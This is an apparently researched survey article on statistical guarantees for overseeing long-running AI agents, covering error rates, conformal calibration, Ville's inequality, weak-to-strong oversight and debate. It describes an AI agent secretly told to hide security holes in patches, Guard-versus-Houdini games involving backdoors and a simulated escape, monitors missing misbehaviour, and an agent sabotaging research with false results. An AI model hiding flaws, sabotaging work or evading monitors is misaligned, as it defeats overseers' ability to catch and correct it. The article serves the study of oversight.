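# Statistical Guarantees for Overseeing AI Agents That Act Over Many Steps

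## What a statistical guarantee says about an agent that acts many times

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a command, receives the result, and chooses again until the task is over. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run for hundreds of steps with little or no human supervision, and operators who monitor them with simple devices such as turn limits and keyword filters. These devices may work well, but nobody has proved anything about how often they stop a good run or let a bad one through. A statistical guarantee is a proved upper limit, under stated assumptions, on how often a specified error occurs. The theory behind such limits comes mostly from sequential analysis, a branch of statistics dating from the 1940s that deals with data arriving one piece at a time, and conformal prediction,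 a family of methods that use a record of past errors to set limits on future ones.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) reports an experiment in which a coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, each with its own test suite. For every problem, the agent wrote three candidate patches, one each with a large, medium and small allowance of steps. About half the time, the experimenters secretly told it to hide a security hole in the most thorough of the three. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then reviewed the patches in ten separate calls, each given the proposed patch and four randomly chosen files from the repository. When the experimenters ignored the reviews and always released the most thorough patch, 55.0% of the released patches contained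 a security hole.

### Runs, verifiers and two error rates

A *run* is a complete sequence of an agent's actions and the environment's responses (most papers call it a trajectory). The *overseer* is the person, model or rule that scores, blocks, corrects or stops the agent. In the example, the overseer is the panel of Haiku calls and the rule that turns their scores into a decision. A *violation* is an action or outcome that the overseer wants to limit, recorded as a loss between 0 and 1. Overman and Bayati record a loss of 1 when the released patch contains a vulnerability and 0 otherwise.

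A *verifier* is a model or program that scores a step or a partial run. In the notation of *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), the history $H_t$ contains the user's request and all actions and observations through step $t$, and the verifier returns the score $S_t = v(H_t)$. The finished run also has a label, acceptable or unacceptable, that depends on the outcome. Chen and colleagues label each run in hindsight by whether it needed intervention, and their examples show why the label is hard to guess from a single step. A tool call may fail, or the agent may repeat an action, in a run that still ends well. Conversely, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in 84.1% of failed coding and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

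An overseer that flags bad runs can err in two ways:

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \Pr(\text{overseer flags the run at some step} \mid \text{run is acceptable}),$$

$$\text{missed detection rate} = \Pr(\text{overseer never flags the run} \mid \text{run is unacceptable}).$$

The words "at some step" matter because an overseer that checks a run 200 times has 200 chances to raise a false alarm. Judging an overseer requires both rates, since one that never flags anything has a false alarm rate of zero, and one that flags every run immediately has no missed detections. Most of the theory is about proving a limit on one rate while making the other as small as possible. Sadhuka and colleagues limit false alarms, and note that swapping the roles of good and bad runs gives the same limit for missed detections.

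The share of alarms that are false is different from the false alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable runs that are flagged. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent safety monitors were on safe runs. A monitor can have a share this high even if its false alarm rate is fairly low. Suppose an overseer with a false alarm rate of 5% and a missed detection rate of 40% reviews 1,000 runs, of which 900 are acceptable. It flags 45 of the acceptable runs and 60 of the 100 unacceptable ones, so 43% of its alarms are false. If unacceptable runs were rarer, this share would be higher, even with the same two error rates.

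### From one step to a whole run

If each step of a run has a 1% chance of error, independent of every other step, a run of 100 steps has no errors with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the chance of at least one error is 63%. In general, a run of $N$ steps with error probability $p$ per step has no errors with probability $(1-p)^N$. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at $p = 1\%$ this probability drops below one half at 69 steps. It also warns that the formula is only a baseline, because agents sometimes recover from errors and their errors are not independent.

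A guarantee should therefore not lean on independence, and it does not have to. The *union bound* states that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

$$\Pr(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_N) \;\le\; \Pr(A_1) + \Pr(A_2) + \dots + \Pr(A_N).$$

The two sides differ only because a run with several errors counts once on the left and once per error on the right. To keep the chance of an error in a 100-step run below 5%, it is enough to keep the chance at each step below 0.05%. If the steps were independent, 0.0513% would be enough, so dropping that assumption barely changes the limit when the target is small. The length of the run matters much more, because the limit per step is the target divided by the number of steps. For 100 steps, the error rate to establish is one in 2,000, compared with one in 20 for a single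 action.

The union bound gives the worst-case chance that a run contains an error, which may be far above the true chance. With a 1% error rate at each of 100 steps, the true chance can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if all errors occur in the same 1% of runs, and 100% if every run contains exactly one error at a random position. Both agents have the same error rate at each step, so step-level statistics can't be used to distinguish them.

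The bound can be nearly exact in short pipelines. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) splits an error allowance of 10% equally between the two stages of an agent that classifies network attacks. In one configuration, the stages missed the right answer in 4.9% and 5.2% of cases, and the whole run missed it in 10.0%. That is almost exactly the sum of the two rates, because the stages hardly ever erred on the same case. When errors do coincide, the paper recommends estimating the overlap and subtracting it, which gives a tighter figure but makes it depend on an estimate.

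Language-model agents' errors cluster over long runs. *Locating Hidden Failures* reports that in software engineering the next step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates are 5.3% and 58.1%. If the software engineering rates stayed constant, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. Independent errors at that rate would leave 0.7% of 100-step runs error-free, while the clustered errors would leave 4.7% error-free. The compounding formula therefore overstates how many runs contain an error and understates how many errors those runs contain. Part of the clustering may occur because the agent reads its own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates from annotated failures that something like this occurred in roughly 20% of failures on the question-answering benchmark GAIA, 33% on the simulated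 shop WebShop and 48% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. These estimates rest on cases sorted by hand, and the paper acknowledges that judging whether a step is correct in such tasks is subjective.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that published curves of success against task length cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant or falls during a task, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Toby Ord had used such curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) to propose a constant hazard, which means a fixed chance of failure per minute of the task given no failure so far, with minutes measured by how long the task takes a human. Under a constant hazard, success decays exponentially with task length and each agent has a half-life. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which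 it succeeds half the time. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on. However, mixing tasks can make the average hazard fall even if the risk within each task is constant. Suppose half the tasks carry a 5% risk of failure at every step and the other half 0.1%. The average risk at the first step is 2.55%. Few runs of the riskier tasks survive 50 steps, so the average risk among surviving runs at the next step is only 0.47%. An overseer who needs the risk within a particular task therefore has to run that task repeatedly.

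The same arithmetic applies to the overseer's own checks. Suppose a verifier's score has a 1% chance of crossing the warning threshold at each check of an acceptable run. Over 100 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. Without independence, the union bound only caps that chance at 100%. Successive scores are rarely independent, because each is computed from the same history plus one more step, so the actual rate may differ from 63% and has to be estimated from whole runs.

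Statisticians call this problem peeking. An experimenter who tests after every batch of data and stops at the first significant result will find effects that are not there. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after looking at whether their results were significant. An overseer that watches a run step by step cannot avoid peeking, because its job is to check the results as they come in.

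### Four kinds of guarantee

A guarantee of "5% risk" can mean very different things depending on how it accounts for time. The table separates four kinds of guarantee, which *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses to classify existing methods. $L_t$ is the loss at step $t$, $\alpha$ is the target, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the method. A *calibration set* is a collection of past labelled runs that the overseer uses to set a threshold before deployment.

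| Kind | Statement | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon, with high probability | With probability at least $1-\delta$ over calibration sets, the chance of an error within a run of at most $T$ steps is at most $\alpha$ | The calibration set (for $\delta$) and the next run (for $\alpha$) |
| Long-run average | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t \le \alpha + \frac{C}{T}$ for every $T$ | Nothing: the bound holds for every possible sequence |
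| Each single time | $\mathbb{E}[L_t] \le \alpha$, for each $t$ separately | The calibration set and the environment at time $t$ |
| All times at once (anytime-valid) | $\Pr(\text{the limit fails at any } t \ge 1) \le \alpha$ | The run or stream of events as it unfolds |

The fixed-horizon guarantee has two probabilities because both the calibration set and the later runs are subject to chance. Suppose $\alpha$ is 5%, $\delta$ is 10%, and 100 companies each collect their own calibration set and set their own threshold. On average, at least 90 of them end up with a false alarm rate of 5% or less. The others drew an unrepresentative set, so their rate may be higher, and they can't tell that this has happened. Sadhuka and colleagues use the union bound to add the two probabilities, so an operator who wants a single bound of 5% can set $\alpha$ to 4.5% and $\delta$ to 0.5%.

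That single figure is an average over calibration sets. A limit on expected risk does not necessarily protect an operator who has one particular calibration set, a distinction central to *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026). If 90 companies run at a risk of 2% and 10 at 32%, the average is 5%. A regulator who looks at all 100 might accept that average, but a customer of one of the companies at 32% would not.

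The long-run average guarantee does not rely on probability. Overman and Bayati prove theirs for arbitrary sequences of situations, including sequences that an adversary picks. In their coding experiment, a target of 10% led to a realised rate of 9.7%, or about 29 vulnerable patches in 300 problems. However, the bound does not restrict when violations occur. With a 10% target, an agent could take 900 clean actions and then commit 100 violations in a row, and the guarantee would still hold because the average over the thousand actions is exactly 10%. Khosravi and Huo describe a hospital whose contract caps faulty outputs of its clinical assistant at 5% of released answers. A cluster of failures in the first weeks would breach that contract, regardless of the average over the following year.

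A guarantee at each single time limits the average fraction of parallel deployments that commit a violation at a given step. With a 5% limit, an average of at most 50 out of 1,000 deployments commit a violation at step 37, and at most 50 at step 38, but these may be different deployments. If violations were independent across steps and occurred at the 5% limit, 99.4% of the deployments would commit at least one within 100 steps. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) presents a well-known method for this kind of guarantee. It gives more weight to chosen data points, such as recent ones, so that the limit degrades only moderately when conditions drift. Such a guarantee suits a system that makes one prediction for each of many unrelated customers. For an agent in the middle of a long task, it limits only the risk at each step, like the 1% per step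 at the start of the compounding calculation.

An anytime-valid guarantee applies a single probability to the agent's whole run. At 5%, an average of at most 50 out of 1,000 deployments ever break the limit, whether they run for ten steps or ten million, and the overseer can check as often as it likes and stop at any time. Ramdas and colleagues draw the same distinction for estimates. An ordinary 95% confidence interval holds at one sample size fixed in advance, while a confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value together with probability 95%. Methods differ in what they limit. One may guarantee that no false alarm ever occurs, and another that a running estimate of the violation rate is never too low. In the second case, the agent can commit violations every day without contradicting the guarantee, as long as the estimate never falls below the true rate.

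### Exchangeability, and how agents break it

A guarantee based on a calibration set requires assuming that past runs resemble the next one. The usual assumption is that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable runs can also depend on one another.

The false alarm rate follows from exchangeability by an argument about ranks. Suppose we have 99 past acceptable runs and one new acceptable run, and we record the highest suspicion score that the verifier gave at any step of each run. If the 100 runs are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest value, so (leaving ties aside) the new run exceeds all 99 past values with probability 1/100. Setting the alarm threshold at the highest past value therefore gives a false alarm rate of 1%, averaged over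 calibration sets. This holds however good the verifier is and however its scores are distributed. The argument treats each whole run as one data point, so the steps within a run need not be exchangeable, and they plainly aren't, since later steps depend on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues need exchangeability only within each class of runs, acceptable and unacceptable. This allows dependence between runs but rules out any systematic shift, within either class, between the recorded runs and future ones.

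Agents can produce such a shift by acting. If a coding agent merges a patch on Monday, its run on Tuesday starts from a changed code base and no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) named the one-step version feedback covariate shift, in which the new inputs depend on the data already collected while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the definition to many steps, over which the shifts can accumulate. The overseer can add to the shift. If it blocks actions in deployment but nothing was blocked during calibration, the calibration set contains no runs that continue after a block.

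The second problem is retraining. A threshold describes the behavior of one *policy*, the rule by which the agent picks actions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that, for robot-style controllers, a threshold calibrated under one policy holds only for that policy, and using it for the next requires an extra margin that reflects how far the two policies' runs differ. In Khosravi and Huo's hospital, the model receives an update every week and its confidence scores change along with its answers, so by February a limit calibrated in January describes a model that is no longer in use.

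A calibrated guarantee is still possible in principle without exchangeability. Prinster and colleagues prove that conformal prediction extends to any joint distribution with a density, provided one can compute how probable each possible ordering of the data would have been. Ten past points and one new one have 39,916,800 orderings, and the method also requires knowing the distribution, which is usually unknown. The agent's own behaviour is an exception, because a developer can compute the probability that a given policy assigns to each action. If only the policy changes, the developer can therefore reweight past data to correct for the shift. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) builds on this. Its guarantee applies across a population of deployments, and the method may need recalibration if the tasks themselves change, since the developer cannot compute how probable different tasks are.

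### Wealth in an unfavourable game

Anytime-valid guarantees come by another route, which needs neither exchangeable runs nor a fixed horizon. It starts from a gambler. He begins with a wealth of 1, may stake any part of it on each round, can never borrow, and plays a game in which no bet has a positive expected gain. His wealth $W_t$ after round $t$ is then a non-negative *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value:

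$$\mathbb{E}[W_t \mid \text{everything up to round } t-1] \le W_{t-1}.$$

In oversight, the gambler bets that the run is going badly, at odds that would be fair or unfavorable to him if the run were acceptable. If he still wins a lot of money, the run is probably not acceptable.

Suppose that in acceptable runs the verifier issues a warning at any given step with probability at most 10%, whatever has happened before. Let each warning multiply the gambler's wealth by 2.8 and each quiet step multiply it by 0.8. If the warning probability is exactly 10%, the expected factor is $0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the bet is fair. If warnings are rarer, the expected factor is below 1. Three warnings in a row raise his wealth from 1 to 21.95, and four warnings and five quiet steps, in any order, raise it to 20.1. In a bad run where warnings come at 40% of steps, wealth grows by a geometric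 average of about 32% per step and passes 20 after about eleven steps. Chen and colleagues use a bet of this form on rules learned from past runs, and other methods build similar wealth processes directly from verifier scores.

How often would a gambler reach 20 in an acceptable run? *Ville's inequality*, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, gives the answer for every such game:

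$$\Pr(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

If wealth starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An overseer that raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how long the run is.

To prove the inequality, suppose the gambler quits when his wealth first reaches $1/\alpha$, or at round $n$ if it has not done so by then. Quitting just means staking nothing from then on, and no way of playing an unfavourable game raises expected wealth, so his expected wealth when he quits is at most 1. Let $q$ be the probability that he reaches the target by round $n$. If he reaches it, he holds at least $1/\alpha$, and otherwise he holds at least 0 because he cannot go into debt. His expected wealth is therefore at least $q/\alpha$. Since it is also at most 1, $q \le \alpha$. This holds for every $n$, so letting $n$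 grow without limit gives the inequality. The step that bounds $q$ is Markov's inequality, the fact that a non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 is at least $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, and *Positive Semidefinite Matrix Supermartingales* (2024) describes Ville's result as a "stopped" version of Markov's. The result depends on the ban on debt, because a gambler with unlimited credit who doubles his stake after each loss will eventually be ahead by any amount he likes.

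A union bound would apply Markov's inequality separately at each step and add up the error probabilities. Over 100 steps, the gambler's wealth would have to reach 2,000 before an alarm to keep the same 5% limit, and no finite threshold would work for a run of unknown length. Ville's inequality requires only 20, however long the run. This threshold is slightly stricter than necessary because wealth moves in jumps and overshoots it, as 21.95 overshoots 20, though Ramdas and colleagues regard this as minor in practice. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives a threshold below $1/\alpha$ for an overseer who knows that no run will exceed $N$ steps. That threshold remains valid up to step $N$ and may fail beyond it.

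The weak point of this guarantee is that the odds may be wrong. The 10% in the example has to hold at every step of every acceptable run, given everything that came before, and the inequality provides no way to check that it does. If warnings in acceptable runs actually come 15% of the time, the expected factor per step is 1.10 and the game favours the gambler. In a run of unlimited length, his chance of passing 20 when nothing is wrong is then more than one in four, rather than at most 5%. The difficulty that exchangeability handled by assumption therefore remains, because someone still has to set the odds and decide which data to base them on.

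## Common oversight methods and the guarantees they lack

Most overseers used in practice stop a run after a fixed number of turns, search its text for suspicious words, ask a person to approve each action, or get a score from another model. These methods don't assign odds.

A turn limit guarantees only a maximum run length. By the union bound, a cap of 50 turns keeps the chance of a violation during the run at or below 5% if the chance on each turn is at most 0.1%. But the cap does not establish that 0.1% limit, and an agent can do its damage on the first turn. The false alarm rate of a turn limit is the share of acceptable runs that need more turns than the cap allows, which an operator can learn only from past runs. A keyword filter flags a run when a listed string appears, such as a shell command that deletes files. It will stop an agent that is deleting its own temporary files, and it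 will miss the same deletion inside a script with a harmless name. Neither the filter's false alarm rate nor its miss rate has a proven limit.

If an agent can act only with a person's approval, it commits only the violations that the person approves, so any guarantee depends on the reviewer's error rate. Suppose a reviewer catches each harmful action with probability 90%, independently of the others. In a run with ten harmful proposals, at least one gets through 65% of the time. To prove a limit on the error rate, an operator would need a labelled sample of the reviewer's past decisions and would have to assume that future decisions resemble them. That assumption fails if the reviewer gets tired, or if the agent's requests change in response to what gets approved. Careful review is also expensive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023)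 gives the example of a language model that drafts laws and contracts. A misplaced comma in such a document has cost companies and governments millions, but no developer can pay experts to read a whole contract for every training example.

### Judges, process reward models and fixed thresholds

A language-model judge is a general model prompted to score an agent's work. A process reward model is a verifier trained on runs in which each step is labeled correct or incorrect. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues used Claude Haiku 3.5 as a judge, asking it after each tool call how likely the run was to succeed, and used an existing process reward model to score each step of written reasoning. Scores like these can be informative, and better training can make them more so, but training alone cannot limit the errors of decisions based on them.

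The usual decision rule is a fixed threshold, such as flagging a run whenever the verifier puts its chance of success at 1% or less. The false alarm rate, the share of acceptable runs that are flagged, can be far above 1% even if the verifier is *calibrated*, meaning that 30% of runs with a score of 0.3 turn out to be acceptable, and likewise for every other score. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example, restated here in counts. Suppose the verifier gives 99,000 of 100,000 runs a score of 0.005, and 495 of these turn out acceptable. It gives the other 1,000 a score of 0.5, and 500 of these turn out acceptable. The verifier is calibrated, but the overseer flags all 99,000 low-scoring runs, including 495 of the 995 acceptable runs, for a false alarm rate of 49.7%.

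Calibration limits a different quantity, the share of alarms that are false, which here is 495 out of 99,000, or 0.5%. For a calibrated score and a threshold $c$,

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\Pr(\text{flagged and acceptable})}{\Pr(\text{acceptable})} \le c \cdot \frac{\Pr(\text{flagged})}{\Pr(\text{acceptable})}.$$

In the counterexample, the right-hand side is 99.5% because acceptable runs are so rare. If 90% of runs were acceptable, a single check would produce far fewer false alarms, but they could accumulate over repeated checks. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 runs are acceptable. At each step, the verifier gives a score of 0.05 to 950 unacceptable runs and 50 acceptable ones, and a score of 0.994 to the rest. It is calibrated at every step (up to rounding), and a threshold of 5% produces false alarms on only 0.56% of acceptable runs at any one step. But if a different 50 acceptable runs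 get the low score each time, the overseer will have flagged 5,000 of the 9,000 acceptable runs, or 56%, after 100 steps.

A verifier would avoid this if it had a stronger property, that its score was the true probability of success given everything in the history. Within an acceptable run, the share of acceptable runs divided by the current score would then behave like the wealth of the gambler in an unfavourable game. Ville's inequality would cap the false alarm rate over the whole run at $c$ divided by the share of acceptable runs, which is 5.6% in this example. The usual calibration check cannot establish this stronger property, because it groups runs by score and there are far too many possible histories to check one by one. Real verifiers also lack the weaker property of being calibrated when runs are grouped by score. On the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, Sadhuka and colleagues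 found a false alarm rate of 60% for a raw judge with its threshold at 40%.

A fixed threshold therefore provides none of the four kinds of guarantee unless someone derives it from labelled runs or from a proved property of the scores. Attainable Utility Preservation, which penalises actions that change how well an agent could pursue other goals, also lacks these guarantees. The designer sets the penalty's weight by hand, and Overman and Bayati point out that this does not give a bound on violations.

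AI laboratories also use monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Their documents from 2026 report detection rates for these monitors, estimated from particular sets of test runs. Such a rate would support a limit on missed detections if the test runs were exchangeable with the bad runs that occur in deployment, but test designers usually construct their examples of misbehaviour. The rate can also change from one model to the next, since a new model may reason in a different style or write less down, so developers have to measure it again.

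### Supervision by weaker models

The overseers above watch an agent that already exists. Other methods address *scalable oversight*, the problem of training a good agent even when its supervisors are less capable than it is. In iterated amplification, people split a hard evaluation into parts they can supervise and then recombine the answers. Recursive reward modelling, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, uses models trained to predict human preferences to give feedback to other models, so that each generation helps to train a more capable one. Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a strong model on a weaker model's labels to test whether the strong model can become more accurate than the weaker one.

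The evidence for these methods is mostly experimental and, according to Overman and Bayati, concerns single answers more than sequences of actions. Even a large improvement in average accuracy can leave many errors in a long run. A student that makes the right decision 90% of the time, compared with its teacher's 80%, has halved the error rate but still averages ten errors per 100 decisions. Accuracy measured on a test set also gives no guarantee for inputs unlike that set, which an agent's own actions may produce.

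Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on how oversight holds up as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four games between a "Guard", the overseer, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat oversight. In one, Houdini hides a backdoor in a program and the Guard has to find it. In another, the Guard judges a debate. The others were the party game Mafia and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from its developer. From the win rates, they gave each model one Elo score as Guard, $E_G$, and another as Houdini, $E_H$, using the formula from chess:

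$$\Pr(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

They then fitted lines relating these scores to general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The slopes differed a great deal. In debate, on a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges' scores rose with general ability while debaters' scores stayed flat. In the backdoor game, attackers gained more from general ability than defenders did, though mainly because stronger models more often produced working backdoors, which were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

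The fitted lines are inputs to a calculation about *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model helps to align a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the calculation multiplies the Guard's chances of winning each stage. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer and both roles gain equally from general ability. If neither side has a built-in advantage, the Guard wins a single stage 9.1% of the time and wins both of two 200-point stages 5.8% of the time. If the Guard has a built-in advantage of 300 points, oversight succeeds 36% of the time with one stage, 41% with two and 38% with three. Adding stages therefore helps only in games that favour the Guard, and even then too many stages lower the chance of success.

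For a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues report success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape scenario, with lower rates for larger gaps. These are estimates rather than bounds, and they depend on straight lines fitted to the results of models such as GPT-4o and on the assumption that a Chatbot Arena rating measures general ability. Multiplying the Guard's chances across stages also assumes that how the earlier stages were won does not affect the later ones. In the escape scenario, each pair of models played 50 games, so a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, and a language model decided whether the AI had escaped. Even if the 51.7% figure were exact, it would be the chance that the Guards win a series of games and would not limit how often the resulting agent commits violations.

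### What the debate theorems prove

Of these methods, debate has the most developed theory. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human judges only the narrow point that decides the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a large code change. One debater, acting as reviewer, claims that a function returns a wrong value. The other traces through the function, and after a few exchanges they disagree only about which library version the production system uses. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the change.

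The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so it did not show whether an honest debater with a realistic amount could win. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate removes this assumption for questions that a person could settle by following a written procedure of $T$ steps, some of which call for human judgement. If human judgement is deterministic, one debater writes out a record of all $T$ steps, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that place. The honest side always wins using an amount of computation close to $T$, even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and the number of human judgements does not grow with $T$.

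The paper's main theorem allows for variation in human judgement. In its example, the first debater is a model that reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw. The model gives a 75% probability that a person would see a clear flaw in the study. If the opponent objects, human raters look only at that study, and the first debater wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw. With this protocol, a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5 and a false claim with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap, and by Hoeffding's inequality, 231 independent repetitions are enough to reduce the error to 1%.

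The theorem requires that a human-checkable argument exists and that the debaters can accurately predict human judgement on any question. The judge must also be able to question copies of each debater that cannot communicate with each other, and the answer must not be too sensitive to small changes in human judgement. If a shift of at most $\epsilon$ in the probability of each human answer shifts the probability of the final answer by at most $K\epsilon$, the number of human judgements needed grows with $K^2$. A procedure that requires 1,000 separate approvals can have a $K$ of about 1,000, and the protocol then needs more human judgements than checking everything. Even at $K = 1$, the protocol as written draws about 20 million samples of a single human judgement when a debater objects, though a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave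 open what happens if the judge is systematically wrong on some questions.

Writing out the whole argument is itself a burden, since a coding agent would have to document every piece of its program in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate avoids this by letting the debaters expand only the part in dispute, but it suffers from the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. He divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. His opponent can quickly test that the number is not prime, so both know that one of the claims is false, but finding out which one requires factoring the number, which may be infeasible.

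In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, the prover breaks the claim into subclaims and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover then picks one subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and earns a reward only if the direction is right. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator can spread a little doubt over all the subclaims, leaving the prover no reliable way to earn the reward. However, the estimator can also defeat a correct argument if its conclusion is too sensitive to changes in the subclaims. The theorem therefore requires *stability*, which means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, for some modest constant $\rho$. For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning that majority would require reversing a quarter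 of the favourable studies, so the claim that most studies find the drug works is stable with $\rho = 4$.

Under this condition, an honest prover who can answer all her own subclaims earns an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate with $d$ levels. Against any prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computation, who limits her average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

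where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator's computation grows. This second result does not need stability, so an unstable argument costs usefulness but does not let false claims win on average. The estimator's computation grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level, and ten subclaims already make this factor about a billion. A follow-up theorem concludes that if training reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can, the prover answers correctly with probability above $1 - 5\epsilon$. The tolerance is tight. With $\rho = 4$, five levels and a target of 95%, training has to come within about 2.4 millionths of the equilibrium payoff, and the conditions on the prover's arguments can each fail on at most one question in 410,000. The proof has also needed repair. The version of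 July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which came from the way it defined stability.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) takes up the same kind of problem with one prover instead of two competing ones.

### From one correct answer to a whole run

All of these theorems concern the answer to a question. An overseer could use debate at every step to decide whether the agent's next action is acceptable. For doubly-efficient debate, combining the error probabilities across steps would not be the obstacle. Its theorem holds for each question separately, so the union bound applies, and repeating each debate 381 times instead of 231 would be enough to keep the chance of any wrong verdict in a 100-step run below 5%.

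The theorem's premises are harder to carry over. The theorem proves that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training finds it, and over 100 steps a trained debater would have to play it 100 times. Before the environment responds to an action, there must also be an argument about what the action will do that a human can check. Finally, the theorem defines a correct verdict as one that matches human judgement. If careful reviewers would approve a patch containing a vulnerability nobody could have spotted, approving it is the correct verdict, even though it allows a violation.

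The union bound also gives no useful guarantee for prover-estimator debate over many steps. Debate's guarantee is an average over a fixed distribution of questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that they do not prove the judge can always tell who is right. If a debater answers 99% of such questions correctly, the union bound over 100 steps allows an error in every run. The distribution also shifts during a run, because each action changes the situation and therefore the next question. An agent that ends up, by accident or design, in situations where debate gives wrong answers can commit violations at every step while average accuracy on the training questions stays at 99%.

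One could instead debate a single question about the finished run, such as whether all of its steps were acceptable. The 2025 protocol is poorly suited to this kind of claim because a single bad step makes it false, so by the union bound its stability constant can be as large as the number of subclaims. If the debaters repeatedly split a run of 128 steps in half, there are seven levels with $\rho = 2$ at each, and training takes on the order of $2^7 = 128$ debates to produce a useful signal. That is no better than ordinary recursive debate, and the verdict arrives after the agent has acted.

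### A safety case based on average error

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) reply to this objection in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They propose accepting some errors, keeping the average error rate low by continuing to train the system while it is in use, and deploying it only where a small number of errors cannot be disastrous.

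In this setting, an AI company uses an agent for AI research and fears that the agent might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The developers use debate to evaluate every action, and they retrain the agent every $k$ steps. They check the finished paper more thoroughly and use it only if it passes each of several debates. The argument holds only if training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, that equilibrium has a low error rate, retraining keeps the rate from rising above some $\varepsilon$ in deployment, and the setting can tolerate errors at that rate.

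The mathematical guarantee behind continued training bounds total regret, the shortfall compared with an aligned system. If one decision can do at most $D$ damage and the training signal is perfect, the shortfall over $T$ steps is at most of the order of $Dk\sqrt{T}$, so the bound on the average per step shrinks as $Dk/\sqrt{T}$. With $D = 1$ and $k = 100$, and ignoring the constant factor, the bound on the average after 10,000 steps is 1, which is already the most damage one decision can do. After a million steps it is 0.1. This resembles the long-run average guarantee. It limits damage in the early steps very little, and it allows errors to cluster.

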